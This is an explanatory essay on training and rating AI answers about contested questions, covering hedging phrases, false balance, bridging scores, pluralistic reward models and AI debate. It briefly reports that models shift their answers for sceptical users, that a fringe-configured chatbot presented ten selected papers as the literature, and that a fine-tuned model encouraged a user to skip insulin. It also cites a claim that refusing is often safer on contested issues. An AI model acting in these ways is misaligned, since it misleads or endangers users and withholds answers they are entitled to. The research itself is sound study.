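Rounding probabilities to a few phrases loses little precision. If five phrases stand for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, an honest model's probability is never more than 10 points from the nearest of these values, so rounding adds at most 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected penalty. The larger risk is that a model uses the phrases inconsistently.

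Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They required only that a model use a phrase such as "perhaps" with roughly the same confidence each time, even if people use it differently. For every phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, again measuring confidence by how often other sampled responses contradicted the sentence. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the phrase elsewhere.

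Within one dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. Across datasets they were off by 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A phrase whose meaning a developer had measured on trivia questions could therefore mean something quite different in an answer about medicine. The phrases also differed little in the confidence they expressed, so "possibly" and "probably" might stand for nearly the same internal confidence, even though the models' confidence ranged from near zero to near one.

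Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that consistency came from counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. With that category excluded, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models were much less reliable at choosing which hedge to use than at identifying whether a sentence needed one.

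This favours training the confidence score first and choosing the words afterwards. In the metacognitive-feedback method, Liu and colleagues train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence, and a second model then rewrites the answer using hedges that match the scores. Human judges comparing qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness preferred the results to those of the strongest competing method in 96 per cent of comparisons on average. They did not assess whether a reader could recover the intended probability. Separating the steps also helps on contested questions, because a reward model that penalises hedged text never scores the hedges.

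The rewriting step needs different wording for each of the three meanings of 70 per cent. "Probably" suits a chance, "most specialists surveyed" suits a share of experts, and "low-certainty evidence" suits a GRADE rating. If the step rewrote a 70 per cent share of experts as "probably true", the answer would contain a claim that training had never scored.

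## Judging how minority positions are treated

An answer that leaves out a minority's argument may hide a position that turns out to be right, and one that gives a small minority half the space suggests that the experts are evenly split. A rater has to judge whether the answer gave the minority fair coverage, usually long before anyone knows who is right.

### Two minorities, one right and one wrong

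In the 1970s nearly every doctor blamed stomach ulcers on acid. In the early 1980s two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium was responsible. They were right about most ulcers, and won a Nobel prize in 2005. Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* describes how researchers had already pursued both explanations in parallel from the late nineteenth century until 1954, without decisively confirming or refuting either. That year the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than a thousand patients.

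Researchers dropped the hypothesis too early, whether they did so because of Palmer's study, as the usual account has it, or before it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, concluded from papers published in the decade before the study that researchers had already dropped the idea. Palmer had used a standard stain that shows this bacterium poorly, although the silver stain that Warren later used already existed. A controlled trial of antibiotics, the obvious test, was still decades away.

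Someone in 1960 could have answered honestly without predicting any of this, by reporting that most doctors blamed acid, that some earlier researchers had suspected bacteria, and that one large search, using a single stain, had found none.

Cold fusion began as a minority position in March 1989, when chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a simple cell containing palladium and heavy water gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. They attributed the heat to the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists could test this at once, because they knew what deuterium fusion produces. *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) lists three outcomes: helium-3 and a neutron, with 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy; tritium and a proton, with 4.03 MeV; or helium-4 and a gamma ray, with 23.9 MeV.

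In ordinary fusion the third outcome is very rare and the other two are about equally common. One watt is about 6.2 trillion MeV per second, so each watt of heat would need about 1.7 trillion fusions a second. Roughly half of those would release a neutron, so a cell producing one watt should have emitted more than 800 billion neutrons a second. By June, government laboratories were reporting their searches to the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989), which advised the US Department of Energy. One had found no radiation of any kind above background.

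The board's final report, *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), followed in November. Beaudette (2005), a defender of the field, wrote that the researchers who carried on had never assumed a textbook reaction, and that critics were wrong to demand neutrons. This reply protects the hypothesis only by adding a kind of fusion that nobody had seen before.

Both minorities were small, so an observer could not have told which was right by counting supporters. The record of tests was more informative, because nobody had yet tried the most direct tests of the bacterial hypothesis, while cold fusion had failed its most direct test within three months. That is a reason to treat the two differently, but it would not have guaranteed a correct judgment. Most neglected hypotheses are wrong, and the ulcer story is famous partly because it is unusual.

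### What balance does to readers

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether opposing quotations mislead people who also see the exact percentages of experts on each side. (He is not the Koehler who studied scientists' judgments of research on extrasensory perception.) He showed each of 393 people one statement from the Chicago panel of economists and the percentages who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some people also read one comment from each side. On a carbon tax, 93 per cent of the economists had agreed and 2 per cent had disagreed, while on the $9 minimum wage they were almost evenly split.

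When the economists largely agreed, people who read the two comments perceived less agreement and were less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide policy. The comments made little difference when the economists were divided. Giving each side one comment is therefore most misleading on settled and leaning questions, and does little harm to a reader's impression of the experts on a fully contested question such as the minimum wage.

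Koehler had found the same pattern with film critics. Two clashing excerpts made it harder for participants to tell films that critics agreed were good from films that divided them, even when participants also saw a full count of the reviews. The effect was small, but larger when participants first had to rate each excerpt. Vivid quotations seem to distract readers from numbers.

All of Koehler's participants saw the figures, so we can't tell from his experiments how much the figures helped. Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2021) tested this more directly in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when a consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. When people then read a statement of where most experts stand, their estimates did not fall, and some rose. *The influence of weight of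 evidence strategies* (2016) also found that telling readers how expert opinion is divided reduced the uncertainty that conflicting claims had created. A statement of expert support therefore helps a great deal, but Koehler's results suggest it may not completely cancel the effect of two opposed quotations.

Adding more people to the majority's side is less effective. In a study by Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, 887 people, mostly students, watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The debate had either three defenders of the vaccine and three deniers, or five defenders and one denier. Watching it reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated, and across three experiments the researchers found no reliable benefit from outnumbering the denier. However, the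 total number of arguments stayed the same, so the researchers varied the number of guests but not the space given to each side.

Two other measures did help. In the second and third experiments, intention to be vaccinated fell less among participants who first read a short explanation of false balance. A reply to the denier's arguments helped more. On the researchers' measure of effect size, the reply's effect on intention was about twice that of the explanation in the second experiment (0.078 against 0.037) and about seven times in the third (0.129 against 0.018).

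These debates measured persuasion, which is the wrong goal for a summary of evidence. Rode and colleagues (2021) note that messages about consensus reliably raise people's estimates of it, while their effects on other attitudes are less clear. The estimate is what matters for rating an answer. An answer that teaches a reader that 93 per cent of economists agree about a carbon tax has served that reader well, even if the reader still opposes one.

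### Four rules for dividing the space

Equal time is the traditional rule in journalism. Its defenders argue that it keeps the reporter's own opinions out and lets the audience weigh the positions. Despite his results, Koehler suggests that balance may matter more than ever when people can choose news that confirms their views. Equal time works tolerably well for the minimum wage but fails for the carbon tax, where it would give the 2 per cent as much room as the 93 per cent.

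Another rule is to give each position space in proportion to its expert support. Koehler proposes something close to this as an experiment, with comments from each side in proportion to their numbers. A rater could easily check an answer against the expert distribution in an evidence record. But in a 200-word answer, a position held by 3 per cent of specialists would get six words, too few to state any argument. The rule also favours the majority, as expert-based scoring does, and in 1960 it would have left the bacterial hypothesis with almost no space.

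Writers can also give each view space according to the evidence for it. The communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody, whom Koehler quotes, asked reporters to find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and to tell the audience. The BBC Trust and the American broadcaster NPR have adopted similar guidance. Wikipedia's "due weight" policy is similar, but editors give each view space according to its prominence in reliable published sources. They ignore its popularity among the public or among themselves, and may leave out the views of tiny minorities altogether.

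This rule works well for cold fusion but badly for the hypothesis that a bacterium causes ulcers. A hypothesis can lack evidence because it failed its tests or because nobody ran them, and counting published sources doesn't distinguish the two cases. Applying the rule also requires someone to weigh the evidence, and on a contested question, how to weigh it is part of the dispute.

The last rule guarantees a fixed minimum of space to any position with serious support. John Stuart Mill gave the main argument for it in *On Liberty* (1859), which is that a silenced opinion may be true and that people who never meet the opposing case don't properly understand their own. The US Department of Energy acted in this spirit when it agreed to review cold fusion again in 2004. James Decker, a department official, told Physics Today in *DOE warms to cold fusion* that there might be some interesting science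 in it. The rule's weak point is deciding what counts as serious. If anyone can claim the minimum, so can a company that manufactures doubt, and an answer that had to give forty words to each of ten positions would have no room left for the findings.

The fixed minimum seems the best starting point for training, provided that a position qualifies only if its opponents take its argument seriously. Instead of setting a word count, the minimum should require an answer to state the position, its best argument, the main objection, and how much support it has. A position whose argument has failed would not qualify, but if a user asks about it, the answer should explain why the argument failed. This recommendation is based on indirect evidence, because none of the experiments above compared these rules in answers written by a language model.

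### Four tests on one paragraph

A rater can check these items one at a time, for example in a hypothetical answer to the question "What is cold fusion, and do scientists accept it?"

> In 1989 two chemists claimed to have fused atoms in a jar of heavy water. Their followers still believe ordinary nuclear fusion can happen at room temperature, although nobody has ever measured extra heat. Some scientists remain unconvinced, and the debate continues.

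**Would people who hold the position accept the description?** The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to find out, the "ideological Turing test", in a post for Econlib (2011). He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians.

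A developer could mix a model's description of a position with five written by people who hold it, and ask other holders to pick out the model's. If 30 holders guessed at random, about five would succeed, and ten or more would do so only about 2 per cent of the time. Ten correct guesses would therefore suggest that the description is inaccurate, or at least that its style gives it away. Caplan warned that people should be compared within the same field, and that the test works less well for highly idiosyncratic views. The test covers only the description, and supporters should not be able to veto the answer's account of objections or numbers.

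The invented paragraph would fail. Beaudette denies that the researchers ever assumed ordinary fusion, and few of them would call themselves "followers".

**Does the answer give their strongest argument?** The paragraph gives none. Cold Fusion Now's *Did the 2004 US DoE review reject cold fusion?*, a page on an advocates' site, says the best evidence comes from experiments in which heat and helium appear together. It says the reviewers missed this because of how the researchers presented it. This is a good reason to ask people who hold a minority position for their strongest argument instead of relying on a panel's account.

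The argument can also be checked. If each fusion produced one helium-4 atom and 23.9 MeV, every watt of heat should come with about 260 billion helium atoms a second. A steady match would be hard to dismiss, although helium from the air could leak into the cell and mislead the experimenter.

**Does it give the reason most experts reject the position?** An answer that says only that most experts "remain unconvinced" does not. For cold fusion, it should say that laboratories looked for the radiation physicists expected and did not find it, and that no accepted theory explains how fusion could release its energy without that radiation. Leaving this out makes the sceptics look merely stubborn. The reply that helped viewers in the vaccination debates served a similar purpose. Experts who reject the position should check how the reason is worded, just as its supporters check how the position is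 described.

**Does it state the support correctly?** The paragraph understates the support for extra heat by saying that nobody has measured it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion* reported that four outside scientists who examined the Utah work found evidence of excess heat but no proof of fusion. The Kurzweil Library's *US review rekindles cold fusion debate* (2004) reported that the 18 reviewers in 2004 split about evenly on whether the experiments were producing heat, but agreed that there was not enough evidence of fusion. The paragraph therefore greatly overstates the support for fusion itself when it says that "some scientists remain unconvinced." The rater has to check the stated support for each claim separately, because a position can have respectable support for its observations and almost none for its explanation.

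A version that passes might read:

A small group of researchers holds that deuterium can fuse inside palladium at room temperature, releasing heat and helium but few neutrons. Their main evidence is experiments in which they report heat and helium together. Most physicists reject the claim because known deuterium fusion produces radiation that laboratories looked for in 1989 and did not find. In a 2004 US government review, 18 reviewers split about evenly on whether the experiments produced unexplained heat, but agreed that the evidence did not establish fusion.

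This version gives the minority's view more words than its share of physicists would justify. It still doesn't create false balance, because the reader learns how few physicists accept the claim and why. Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005) summarized the review as finding the claims no more convincing than they had been 15 years earlier, a verdict that would not surprise a reader of the paragraph.

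A developer can run the tests on argument, objection and support using an evidence record that contains all three. The test on description requires people who hold the position, and they may be few or hard to recruit. The developer also has to combine their verdicts with their opponents' verdicts, for example through a bridging score, which gives more weight to approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

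### How models respond to doubters

A model might create false balance without being rewarded for it, by giving way to a sceptical user. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in 135,000 answers from three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Cheon kept each question the same but made the user's remarks around it neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

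None of the models moved towards false balance in these single exchanges. On climate change, Llama responded to strong scepticism with almost three times as much language asserting the consensus. Qwen asserted it somewhat more but in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Users who were only concerned got much the same answers as neutral ones. Because counting phrases is a crude measure, Cheon also had a separate judge compare pairs of Llama's answers. The judge found the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6 per cent of pairs, a clear but modest difference.

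To explain the pattern, Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72 per cent of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral stayed steady because it barely represented the user's doubt, while the other two represented the doubt and held their position anyway. This explanation is plausible but far from proven, because the reported margins of error imply only about 50 examples per model, and when Cheon replaced some of Llama's activations with those from a neutral prompt, the change in behaviour was not statistically significant.

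This steadiness did not hold on every topic or in longer conversations. Llama rebutted vaccine myths slightly less strongly when the user was sceptical, whereas it had rebutted climate myths more strongly. When the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama stated facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. Mistral, which had seemed unaffected, began to assert the consensus more. The longer conversations used few questions, and nobody knows whether larger models behave the same way.

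All three topics are settled, so a firmer answer did little harm. On a contested question, the same reaction would be a fault. Someone who doubted that minimum wages reduce employment might be told more confidently than a neutral user that they do, although the evidence is the same for both. Comparing the answers given to users with opposing views, as in the test for sycophancy, would reveal this.

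The sources given to a model can distort its answers more than a doubtful user does. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two custom versions of ChatGPT, one on gravitational waves and one on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to cite the archive. They did not retrain the model, and choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject.

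Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. The physicists had chosen the papers and written the questions themselves, so their marks are not independent, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Collins and colleagues, who did not test members of the public, add that the non-physicists on their team could not have told the good answers from the bad without help.

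The fringe chatbots would probably do well on two of the four tests. They described the minority's position in terms its holders would recognise, and gave its arguments at length. They failed the other two because they left out why physicists reject the arguments and misstated how much support the arguments have. One answer began by saying what researchers hold "Across the literature", when that literature was ten selected papers. A lay rater who judged only fluency, detail and fairness to the minority could have rewarded that answer.

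Collins and colleagues anticipated the objection that viXra's contributors may turn out to be right. They reply that their argument would still hold, because it is about passing off the archive's material as mainstream science. The same reasoning applies to grading AI answers. An answer written in 1960 that presented the bacterial theory of ulcers as the consensus would have misled readers about the state of medicine, even though the theory was correct.

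The two physicists disagreed most about ordinary ChatGPT's answer to an open question, whether a deeper law could explain the fine-structure constant. ChatGPT said that this had not happened yet but was likely. The physicists' own answer was "we don't know yet". One gave ChatGPT's reply 6 and the other gave it 10. This is a single case, but it shows two specialists disagreeing about how optimistic an answer to an open question can be.

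Training a model to indulge fringe claims may also affect its answers on other subjects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers about food safety that contrasted science with pseudoscience, then tested them on users with unrelated delusions. On a measure of how far a model pushes back, Food-Scientish fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and Food-Pseudo scored 0.10. When a user described skipping insulin because blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes, Food-Pseudo encouraged the belief. These models were trained on examples rather than with a reward, but a developer who rewards sympathetic accounts of minority positions should check that the model does not also become sympathetic to claims like this one.

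## Choosing raters and combining their judgments

To assess how an answer treats a minority position, a developer needs judgments from people who hold the position and people who reject it. Someone also has to check the answer against the evidence. Different people are good at these jobs, and the developer has to combine their judgments into a single reward.

### Lay people, specialists or models

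Lay raters are cheap, and crowds of them can be accurate. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which small, politically balanced groups of online workers rated the accuracy of news headlines. The ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true or false. *Birdwatch* also cites studies that conflict on whether crowds can match professionals when a claim needs outside evidence.

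A fact-checker can usually find out whether a headline is true. When experts disagree on a question, lay raters need a record of the evidence to check an answer against, and they will still miss any evidence the record omits.

Specialists can notice when an answer omits a study or gives a weak version of an argument, but they are scarce, expensive and more likely than most people to have taken a side in print. It makes sense to save their time for writing the record and for checking how an answer describes their own position. OpenAI divided the work similarly for HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and a model applied them.

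AI models are the cheapest raters and can mark thousands of answers. However, many give hedged answers lower marks, and ten copies of one model do not provide ten independent ratings. Models are safest when used for narrow checks against the record, with people marking a sample of the same answers.

### Recording beliefs and dividing the work

Before raters see any AI answers, the developer can take a minute to ask them for their own answer to the question and how sure they are. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether an answer won 56 to 44 because it was better or because more raters already agreed with it. The developer should use the question's wording from the evidence record rather than ask about something broader, such as political party, because raters who share a party may still disagree about red meat. Stating a view may make people more attached to it, so the developer could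 ask a few days earlier, among other questions.

The developer can also hide an answer's conclusion from the people who check its facts. Mahoney's reviewers marked down the same methods when they disliked the results, which they could not have done if they had read only the methods. For the red-meat question, a checker might receive the sentence "Randomised trials found little or no effect" next to the record's entry on trials, and mark it as accurate or inaccurate. The checker never learns whether the answer recommends eating less meat. Other raters, from both sides of the dispute, read the whole answer but judge only whether it describes each position fairly.

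This arrangement costs more because several people do one person's work. It can also miss faults that appear only in the whole answer. Every sentence about the cohort studies may be accurate while the answer omits the trials or ends with "which proves that meat is harmful". Someone still has to apply the criteria for omissions and overclaiming to the full text. The evidence for dividing the work is indirect, mainly Koehler's finding that prior beliefs affect narrow judgments less than general ones.

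### Balancing the panel

Raters who see the conclusion will still favour their own side to some extent. If both sides are equally biased, an even split of raters cancels this, but each answer's raters have to be evenly split as well as the pool. If each answer gets three raters drawn at random from an evenly divided pool, one answer in four will have all three from the same side.

Finding suitable raters takes a lot of screening. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 candidates to find 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones, or almost ten candidates per rater.

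Balancing a panel by position also gives a small camp as many votes as a large one. This does little harm when raters are judging whether a description is fair. But if they vote on which conclusion is right, half of a balanced panel on whether smoking causes lung cancer would deny that it does, and training would reward answers that treat the question as unsettled. A developer should balance panels by position only on questions already classed as leaning or contested. Even then, balancing will not remove a dislike of hesitant answers that both camps may share.

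### Bridging scores

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has a similar problem with Community Notes, short texts that users write to add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note to the public only if enough raters with different points of view rate it as helpful.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, described the original method when the programme was called Birdwatch. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

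μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is the user's leniency. The number f_u places the user on a scale of viewpoints, which the program infers from the ratings alone, and f_n shows which end of the scale the note appeals to. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side and negative when on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's quality, or bridging score, meaning the approval that leniency and shared viewpoint do not explain.

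The program chooses values that keep its predictions close to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each quality or leniency term and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint term. Explaining approval by quality therefore incurs five times the penalty of explaining it by viewpoint.

Suppose that μ is 0.5 and that five users of average leniency, all at position 1 on the scale, rate a note as helpful. The prediction has to rise by 0.5 to match their ratings. With the users' values fixed, the model incurs the smallest penalty by assigning about 0.42 to shared viewpoint and only 0.08 to quality. A note needed a quality of at least 0.40 to appear publicly, so approval from one camp would not be enough.

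A developer could apply the same formula to AI answers. For example, everyone in camp one and nobody in camp two might find a confident answer helpful, while 65 per cent of each camp finds a careful summary helpful. This example places the camps at 1 and −1, keeps μ at 0.5, and ignores the penalties, which matter little when there are many ratings.

| Answer | Camp one approves | Camp two approves | Average, 50 raters from each camp | Average, 70 from camp one and 30 from camp two | Quality |
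|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 100% | 0% | 50% | 70% | 0 |
| Careful | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.15 |

A plain average would also choose the careful summary if the camps were equal in size, but it switches to the confident answer when they are unequal. The quality scores stay the same in both cases, so bridging can partly substitute for a balanced panel when the developer cannot recruit one.

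This method can favour a confident answer over one in the middle. If 95 per cent of camp one and 45 per cent of camp two liked the confident answer, its quality would be 0.20, higher than that of the careful summary. Twitter's scale of viewpoints had only one dimension, because a second hardly improved the predictions. If that dimension mostly separates left from right, it will not separate people who disagree about red meat, and an answer could get a high quality score because raters share its belief about meat. Replacing f_u with each rater's recorded belief would avoid this.

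Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging methods were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the earlier rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful", reduced agreement by 22 per cent. Both Democrats and Republicans also found the notes chosen by bridging more helpful, and the difference was larger among Republicans. In a later survey, the reduction in agreement was 26 per cent. However, the researchers counted a note as informative if it made readers less likely to agree with the post, which is a sound measure only if the note is right.

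### Training a model on bridging scores

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), a team that included Community Notes staff, proposed using these scores to train language models. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would first predict how various types of user would rate a new note. The bridging formula would then turn the predicted ratings into a quality score, which would be the reward. Language models could write notes, but only people would decide which to publish.

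Li and colleagues propose this method but did not train a model with it. They expect several problems. A model could learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are false. It could settle on a bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest also rewarding novelty. It could also produce more notes than people have time to rate.

Bland answers would be a particular problem on contested questions. An answer such as "The evidence is mixed and more research is needed" might please both sides of the minimum-wage dispute more than Neumark and Shirley's count of negative estimates, which one side would dislike. Rewarding novelty would not fix this, because an answer can be new and still contain no findings.

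### Agreement between camps is not truth

The main objection to bridging is that people who disagree about most things can still share a mistake. A panel of doctors in 1960 might have disagreed about how to treat stomach ulcers and still approved an answer that attributed them to acid. A true statement can also fail because one camp rejects it. If half of a panel in 1965 had worked for tobacco companies, "smoking causes lung cancer" might have received a quality score of zero, while "scientists are still studying the question" could have scored higher.

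Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, accept that there is no ground truth for a note's quality. They try to get more out of the ratings by estimating how well each rater tracks quality. Their formula multiplies i_n, the note's estimated quality, by ρ_u, which is larger for users whose ratings, once adjusted for leniency and viewpoint, follow the quality estimates learned from everyone's ratings. A user who rates carelessly gets a ρ_u near zero and has almost no influence.

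Measuring raters' reliability before removing the effect of their viewpoints can make partisans look reliable, because ordinary methods measure reliability by consistency, and a partisan who always votes the same way is very consistent. Goyal and colleagues remove the effect of viewpoint first. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election, their method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes. Its scores were also harder for coordinated groups to shift in simulated attacks.

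The real notes have no ground truth, so "accuracy" on them means closeness to the score a note would get from many more ratings. The method therefore reaches the crowd's verdict sooner, whether or not that verdict is right. It could also reduce the influence of a specialist who notices an error that everyone else missed. The original Birdwatch filters carried a similar risk because they removed roughly half of the raters, including anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 per cent of the time.

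The objection is much weaker if a developer uses bridging only to judge what approval can settle, such as whether an answer describes a position fairly, and not whether trials found an effect. The fairness of a description depends largely on whether the position's supporters and opponents accept it. The developer could first mark answers against the evidence record, discard those that fail, and then use bridging scores to rank the rest. The bland answer would be discarded at the first step because it earned no points on the red-meat criteria.

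### Keeping several reward models

Bridging still gives each answer a single score. In 2025, Halpern, Micha and colleagues proposed in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* to keep several reward models that rank answers differently. They call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the share of models that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. The models can have different weights in this share.

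Suppose that 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B. A single reward model that scores A higher predicts that 100 per cent do, which gives a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. Two reward models weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the first scoring A higher and the second scoring B higher, together predict 70 per cent, so the error is zero.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but that a fairly small set can come close. They also prove that a developer can remove models that encode extreme preferences without losing much calibration. Their training method first fits one reward model to the raters' vote shares. It then trains a second model on the first model's errors, adjusts the weights, and repeats. The method doesn't require data on who cast which vote.

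On four collections of preferences, sets of two to four reward models often had lower error than the best possible single model that picks one answer outright. Gains levelled off at around six models. A Bradley-Terry reward model can do better than this comparison suggests, because the gap between its scores also expresses the vote share. But training with a low penalty weight would still push the language model towards near-unanimity. Halpern and colleagues avoid this by training a separate language model on each reward model.

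Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the resulting language models. The system can pick one at random according to the weights, let the user choose, or collect all their answers and present or merge them. On the minimum wage, random choice would tell 70 per cent of users that there are no job losses and the rest that there are, and letting users choose would allow each side to get the answer it prefers. Merging is more promising, because the separate models could supply the positions for a summary. Even so, the weights would reflect expert opinion only if the raters were a fair sample of experts. Halpern and colleagues also warn that their method may not suit highly contested issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

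### Modelling what each rater knows and believes

Changing how much the reward model learns from each vote can also improve it. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual correctness than existing methods did.

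A simple version of this idea multiplies the score gap by a number k, which is 1 for a fully informed rater and 0 for one who is guessing. If answer A scores 2 points more than B, an informed rater should choose it 88 per cent of the time. A rater with a k of 0.25 should choose it only 62 per cent of the time, so a vote for B from this rater is less surprising and changes the scores less.

This treats ignorance as random error, but prior beliefs push votes in a particular direction. A developer who has recorded those beliefs can add a term for them:

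P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + b · m)))

Here m is 1 if A fits the rater's belief and −1 if B does, and training estimates b along with the scores. In the earlier example, raters followed their beliefs 80 per cent of the time, and the ordinary formula gave A a lead of 0.24. With this formula, b is 1.39 and A's lead is zero, which is correct because the answers differed only in their conclusions.

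The method needs raters from both camps. If every rater believes A, a large b with equal scores explains the data just as well as a large lead for A with no b. The method also assumes that belief has the same effect on every vote. The extra term is only an illustration, and a developer would have to test it on real preference data.

### Debate as an aid to biased raters

All these methods correct votes after raters have cast them, whereas debate is meant to improve the votes themselves. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge reads the exchange before deciding.

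Rahman and colleagues tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges were 68 people recruited for their mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Each judge marked a claim as true or false, then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate it or talked to a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time. The judge could ask questions in both versions and gave a final verdict after three rounds.

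| Judges' prior beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The figures of 15.2 and 4.7 are debate's lead over the single adviser, although the paper's summary describes them as improvements in accuracy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The lead is larger among mainstream judges mainly because the adviser misled them. They kept a correct verdict only 39.5 per cent of the time when the adviser argued against it. The lead among sceptical judges was not statistically significant.

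The harm done by the single adviser matters for ordinary feedback because a rater who reads one persuasive answer is in much the same position as the person being advised. Comparing two answers is closer to a debate, but only if the answers disagree and respond to each other.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, using ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. About half of the judges in each experiment started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a narrower question, with three turns each of up to 100 words.

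Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged. The increase is large, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so they ended less than 8 points above chance. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related subtopic that had not been debated, accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after it. The later figure was not significantly above chance, so it is weak evidence that the judges had corrected their general belief.

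Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. This favours collecting separate verdicts, which is also cheaper, over asking a panel to reach agreement.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. Without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that was not quite significant. When the researchers told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate made them slightly less accurate still.

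Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss their verdicts. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models the reverse happened, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference by itself. A developer using model raters should therefore add different models before adding more copies of one.

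Both studies used claims with known answers, so the researchers could count a change of mind as an improvement or a mistake. On a contested question, a judge who is persuaded that minimum wages do not reduce employment may only have been swayed by the more skilled debater. Neither study shows that debate would help on such questions, and asking judges to pick a winner would reward the confident answers that a developer wants to avoid.

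Debate could still help with the parts of an answer that have a correct mark. Li and colleagues suggest that one model could attack a note by checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence, while another defends it. On a contested question, the models would debate whether an answer represents the evidence fairly. The attacker might point out that an answer on red meat cites the trials without mentioning how similar the groups' diets were, and the rater could look this up.

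### Can models predict human disagreement?

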